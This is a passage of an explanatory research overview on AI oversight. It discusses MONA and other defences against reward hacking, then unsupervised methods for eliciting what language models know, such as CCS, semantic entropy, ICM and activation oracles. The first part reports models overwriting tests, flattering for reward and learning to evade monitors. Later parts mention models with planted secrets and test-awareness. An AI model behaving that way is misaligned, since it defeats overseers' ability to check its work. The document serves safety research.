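The best such agent never hacked, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack, so the lack of hacking may not be evidence of safety. Training was also very short, at 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once. Longer training could have produced a competent agent or brought the hacking back.

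A classifier that recognises hacks needs labelled examples of them, which developers wouldn't have for hacks they can't detect. Heath's experiment is therefore more a test of whether MONA tolerates an imperfect overseer than of whether it works with one that doesn't know what the hacks look like. It also only partly confirms the original contrast, because the headline rates come from the team's released results, not from new full-length training runs.

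### Other ways to stop reward hacking

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. Farquhar and colleagues call this patching and consider it sensible while people can still spot the problem and fix it before it does serious harm. Another common method keeps the trained model close to its original behaviour. This limits strange strategies in general, but distance from the original model is a poor measure of danger.

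Wong, Engels and Nanda compared three other approaches in a MATS study with no known connection to Farquhar's stream. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in a programming environment where it could overwrite the tests and in medical conversations where flattery earned part of the reward. One approach penalised attempts that a monitor had flagged as hacks, and another gave them negative rewards. The third, inoculation prompting, asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks. The best interventions performed about as well as training in an environment without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking.

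For hacks a monitor can catch, that result is more practical than MONA's, and some of it applies to single-step hacks such as flattery, which MONA can't address. But Wong and colleagues also found that imperfect monitoring and differences between training runs caused difficulties. Penalising only the hacks a monitor flags can teach a model to evade the monitor. MONA doesn't need to recognise hacks, but it does need an overseer who can judge each step. The study didn't include MONA, so there is no direct comparison. A developer could in principle use both methods.

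### Prospects for frontier models

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training current systems with MONA. They recommended better monitoring first, and saw MONA as preparation for much more capable systems, or for special cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. Ordinary chatbot training on ratings of single replies is already short-sighted in much the same way, so MONA becomes relevant when developers reward agents for the results of long tasks.

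By December 2025 Shah was more open to near-term use. When Rob Wiblin asked whether frontier developers might adopt MONA soon, Shah said it was plausible if multi-step hacking became a serious problem. He also speculated that approval would improve performance at current capability levels, though the paper had not tested this. Ordinary RL gives one final reward for many actions, which makes it hard to tell which ones mattered, while an overseer can praise a good set of tests and mark down a poor choice of software library. Approval would require much more human input.

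One MONA author commented under the blog post that they would like to see the method tested on tasks not chosen for being easy to hack. They had tried more realistic settings, but found it hard to get even ordinary multi-step RL to work on language models at the time. The core team had since moved on to other projects, and the author hoped others would continue the work.

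## Can we find out what a language model knows without knowing the answers ourselves?

We can, but only in part. Several methods get accurate answers from a language model without using correct answers for training. None can yet guarantee that those answers are what the model knows, because other things the model represents can pass the same tests.

### What a model says, represents and knows

Suppose a model reads a hostile film review, followed by a note that a famous critic loved the film. Someone asks whether the review is positive, and the model answers yes. Its activations may represent both the reviewer's opinion and the critic's. If the model could use the hostile tone to predict that the reviewer gave the film one star, it makes sense to say that it knows the review is negative, even though it answered otherwise.

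In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) use "knowledge" roughly this way, as shorthand for real-world information encoded in a model's weights. They care that something in the weights leads to consistently successful predictions, and they set aside the debate about whether models really believe anything.

At each layer, a model computes a long list of numbers for every word fragment it reads. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that a statement is true. Standard statistical methods can find good weights using statements that people have labelled true or false. But the labels include only what people know, so a probe trained on them has the same problem as a model trained to answer truthfully.

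According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a contest for algorithms to solve this problem drew 197 entries, most of which explored approaches the center had also considered.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used a rule of logic instead of labels. They gave a model the question "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". In such a contrast pair, one text is true and the other is false. A probe that detects truth should therefore give them opposite values, even without labels showing which text is true.

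The most obvious difference within a pair is the last word. To remove it, the researchers subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts. They then trained a linear probe p to minimise this loss, averaged over all questions:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

Here x⁺ is the text ending in "Yes" and x⁻ the text ending in "No". The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gives 0.5 would meet that condition, so the second term adds a penalty of 0.25 per question for that probe. The second term alone would be zero for a probe that always gives 0, but the first term penalises that probe by 1. Together the terms push the probe towards giving 1 to one text and 0 to the other. This method is called contrast-consistent search (CCS).

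The loss doesn't determine which value means "true", since a perfect probe stays perfect if you swap its 0s and 1s. Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate, but also described a way to choose without labels.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, against 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. In another test, the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on that model stayed above 82%. This suggests that activations can hold a better answer than the model gives. But the wrong answers didn't mislead most models, and correctly answered questions had a similar effect on behaviour, so the unusual format may have caused the drop. The researchers did not test models that lie.

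### Why consistency is not enough

Burns and colleagues had argued that few features besides truth would satisfy these consistency rules. Farquhar's team was also optimistic at first, as one member recalls in a talk, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. The team then proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question satisfies the rules.

Let h be any such feature, for example 1 if the question has an odd number of letters and 0 if it has an even number. Set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The loss is zero for both values of h:

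| h | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min(1, 0)² = 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | min(0, 1)² = 0 |

No loss can be lower than zero, so a probe that counts letters scores as well as a perfect truth detector. A second theorem extends the result to imperfect probes. Once the loss is slightly corrected to treat 0 and 1 alike, reversing any probe's answers to any set of questions leaves the loss unchanged.

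The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training will find them. In practice, training tends to find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, and the loss gives no reason to expect that feature to be truth.

To see what training finds, Farquhar and colleagues experimented with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and two versions of T5, a smaller Google model. They tested CCS and two standard ways of finding patterns in unlabelled data. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, and k-means sorts the data into clusters. The researchers ran each method from 50 random starting points.

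One experiment added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. On Chinchilla, the methods' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and many CCS runs did so perfectly. Probes trained with labels still worked, so the information about whether a review was positive or negative was there.

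A more realistic experiment inserted a fictional expert's randomly chosen opinion of each review. The methods learned to predict the expert's opinion and largely ignored the review. In the version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the effect was weaker and became clear only when the expert repeated her view several times. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the expert's word matched the last word of the text, rather than her opinion.

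A third experiment used a character whose opinion was implicit. She was an anti-capitalist who sorted texts by topic but refused to say that any were about a company. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes matched her wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answers, and the instruction-trained T5 was accurate throughout.

Even ordinary changes in a prompt's wording affected the probes' accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally made the probes more accurate. The differences were less consistent for the other models. Picking the best prompt would require an answer key, which people who need this method don't have.

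The logical consistency rule also seems to contribute little. CCS and PCA agreed more often than expected from their accuracies, although PCA doesn't use the rule. In Burns and colleagues' own tests, a PCA-based method reached 70.1% accuracy, about one point below CCS. Most of the benefit apparently comes from comparing the two halves of each pair.

### Does truth stand out anyway?

A defender of CCS could reply that nobody adds "Banana" to real text, and that truth may be the most prominent difference between the halves of a natural contrast pair. Burns and colleagues had some evidence for this. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, and a single unlabelled pair was sometimes enough to train a good probe.

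Burns also suggested that a model might contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing what different political groups, superstitious people and celebrities believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of those sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

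The tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* partly support both sides. On school mathematics problems, showing that a character agreed with one solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Superficial distractions therefore do much less damage than Farquhar's experiment with random words suggested.

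But the researchers also used political claims rated by fact-checkers, where the competing feature, political leaning, was already in the data. When the prompt asked whether the claims were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and may not have known whether many of the claims were true, which would make political leaning easier to find.

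One attempted fix, from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024), is to remove distractions before training the probe. The method groups similar contrast pairs, then subtracts the averages within each group. If all the "Banana" texts fall into one group, this removes much of what the word added. Canavan and colleagues tried the method on some of their tests and found that it did not meaningfully change their conclusions.

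### Measuring when a model does not know

Farquhar also worked on the narrower problem of detecting when a model lacks an answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) focuses on confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked twice which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets might name the right variant the first time and a wrong one the second.

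Counting different wordings would exaggerate the uncertainty, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. The researchers therefore sample several answers and put two in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model checks. They then compute the entropy over the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of meaning c. The simplest version of the method estimates it as the share of sampled answers with that meaning. Suppose ten answers split 8 to 2 between two meanings. The entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the ten answers are spread evenly over five meanings, it is ln 5 = 1.61 nats, and if they all mean the same thing, it is 0.

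The team tested this on 30 combinations of models and question sets. For a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for entropy over exact wordings and 70% for asking the model whether its answer was true. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and are now old. Asking the model seemed to work better as models got larger, so the gap may be smaller today.

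Semantic entropy needs no labels, but it measures only disagreement among a model's answers. If the model has learned a popular misconception and repeats it in all ten answers, the entropy is 0, the same as for a fact it knows well. A model that always tells the same lie would also score 0. Farquhar and colleagues state this limit and say such errors need other methods. The grouping can also go wrong. In one example, the method flagged a correct answer because some samples gave a full date and others only the year.

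Researchers continue to develop measures of this kind, as in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*.

### Labels that predict one another

Jan Leike proposed a more ambitious use of consistency in "Unsupervised honesty", a MATS project description. The aim is to label a large set of claims as true or false so that the labels are consistent and each claim is as probable as possible according to the model. Repeatedly improving the labels would make the model more honest without human supervision. Leike wanted to avoid "human simulators", which repeat people's biases.

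Leike and Burns are both among the authors of a method that follows a similar idea, though it did not necessarily come out of the MATS project. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It searches for the set of labels with the highest score, where

score = α × Σ ln P(label | claim and all other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

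and α sets the balance between the two parts. Take four claims: 2 + 2 = 4, 2 + 2 = 5, 3 + 3 = 6 and 3 + 3 = 7. The labels true, false, true, false contain no contradiction, but neither do true, false, false, true. CCS's logic can't choose between them. A language model that sees three of the labels in the first set can easily guess the fourth, because they all fit the concept of correct arithmetic. The second set fits no obvious concept, so its labels are harder to predict and its score is lower.

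The search starts with about eight random labels. It then picks a claim, gives it the label the model finds most likely in view of the others, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and occasionally if it doesn't. Finally, the researchers train the model on the resulting labels. Their accuracy figures, in per cent, were:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on existing labels |
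|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Helpful and harmless replies (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The existing labels in the first two rows are correct answers, while each label in the third is one crowdworker's judgement. The comparison with CCS is imperfect because ICM retrains the model and CCS only reads its activations.

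A task that people do badly is closer to the real problem. When asked which of two blog posts a man had written, people were right only 60% of the time. ICM reached about 80%, as good as training on the true answers. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched one trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. However, another Claude-based model did the scoring, so the result is evidence of agreement with Anthropic's existing standards more than of truthfulness.

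Wen and colleagues say the predictability requirement answers Farquhar's objection. It does rule out features such as the number of letters in a question, which a model would struggle to infer from examples. But a political outlook also makes labels predictable, because someone who knows how a committed partisan judged 99 claims can often guess the hundredth.

In the blog post *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a relative of ICM that needs less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels in earlier work. The method has the model label the claims, uses those labels as examples and repeats the process. On a mixture of mathematics solutions and political opinions, it classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. Ideally it would have shown uncertainty about the opinions, since they had no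 factual answer, but none of the unsupervised methods did this well.

Most methods were also poor at separating safe computer commands from malicious ones when at least 99% of the commands used for training were safe. The exception was a probe trained with labels on an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers. It worked well only on the larger of two Llama models. Without correct answers to check against, people could miss failures like these until they cause serious harm.

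ICM also can't find a concept the model doesn't already associate with the task. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, and ICM did no better than chance at finding it. They accept that people would still have to choose the principles a model should follow and check that it understands them as intended.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why methods such as ICM and debate can raise accuracy without new labels. In a large set of possible answers, many usually fit the available evidence, and preferring simple ones guards against picking a bad one. The theory treats a pretrained model as the best available guide to what is simple, because the model has learned from the largest sample of data. This gives a reason to expect coherent answers to be better on average, but less reason to expect them to avoid mistakes that are common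 in human writing, which may be as coherent to the model as the truth.

### Asking another model about the activations

Newer work replaces the probe with a language model that answers questions about activations in plain English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) further trained a copy of a model to take another model's activations as input alongside a question. Karvonen did this work as a MATS fellow. The copy trained on about a million examples, in which it described a model's instructions, classified texts or predicted the words before and after a set of activations.

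The researchers tested the oracle on models with planted secrets, which gave them an answer key the oracle had never seen. Some models hinted at a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. Other models followed hidden instructions, which the oracle identified 59% of the time, against 52%. Simple prompting tricks, such as having a model complete "The secret is", did at least as well on some secrets.

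An oracle may also cheat by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering from that, a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. One of Karvonen's tests guards against this. The team trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a text that contained only a person's name. The oracle recovered about 14% of the facts from open models and 35% from Claude Haiku 3.5. The models gave more than 80% of them when asked directly, so the oracle missed most of what they knew.

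If an oracle doesn't mention something, that is therefore only weak evidence that it isn't in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations contain from what an oracle can report, and describes concepts that some oracles can no longer detect after further training.

Its positive answers need checking too. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles often guessed wrongly and gave no sign of doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also describes asking the oracle several times and keeping only answers that mostly agree, a partial remedy similar to semantic entropy. This would not catch an oracle that misreads the same activations the same way each time.

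Oracles don't remove the need for labels either. Karvonen's training data included statements that people had marked as true or false, so an oracle could learn to report what people would call true. Tests with planted secrets can't rule this out for questions that nobody can answer.

By November 2026 researchers were using oracles on questions that matter directly for oversight. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in a test or in real use, when the model has written nothing about it. The researchers ask the question with the options in both orders, because an oracle may favour whichever comes last.
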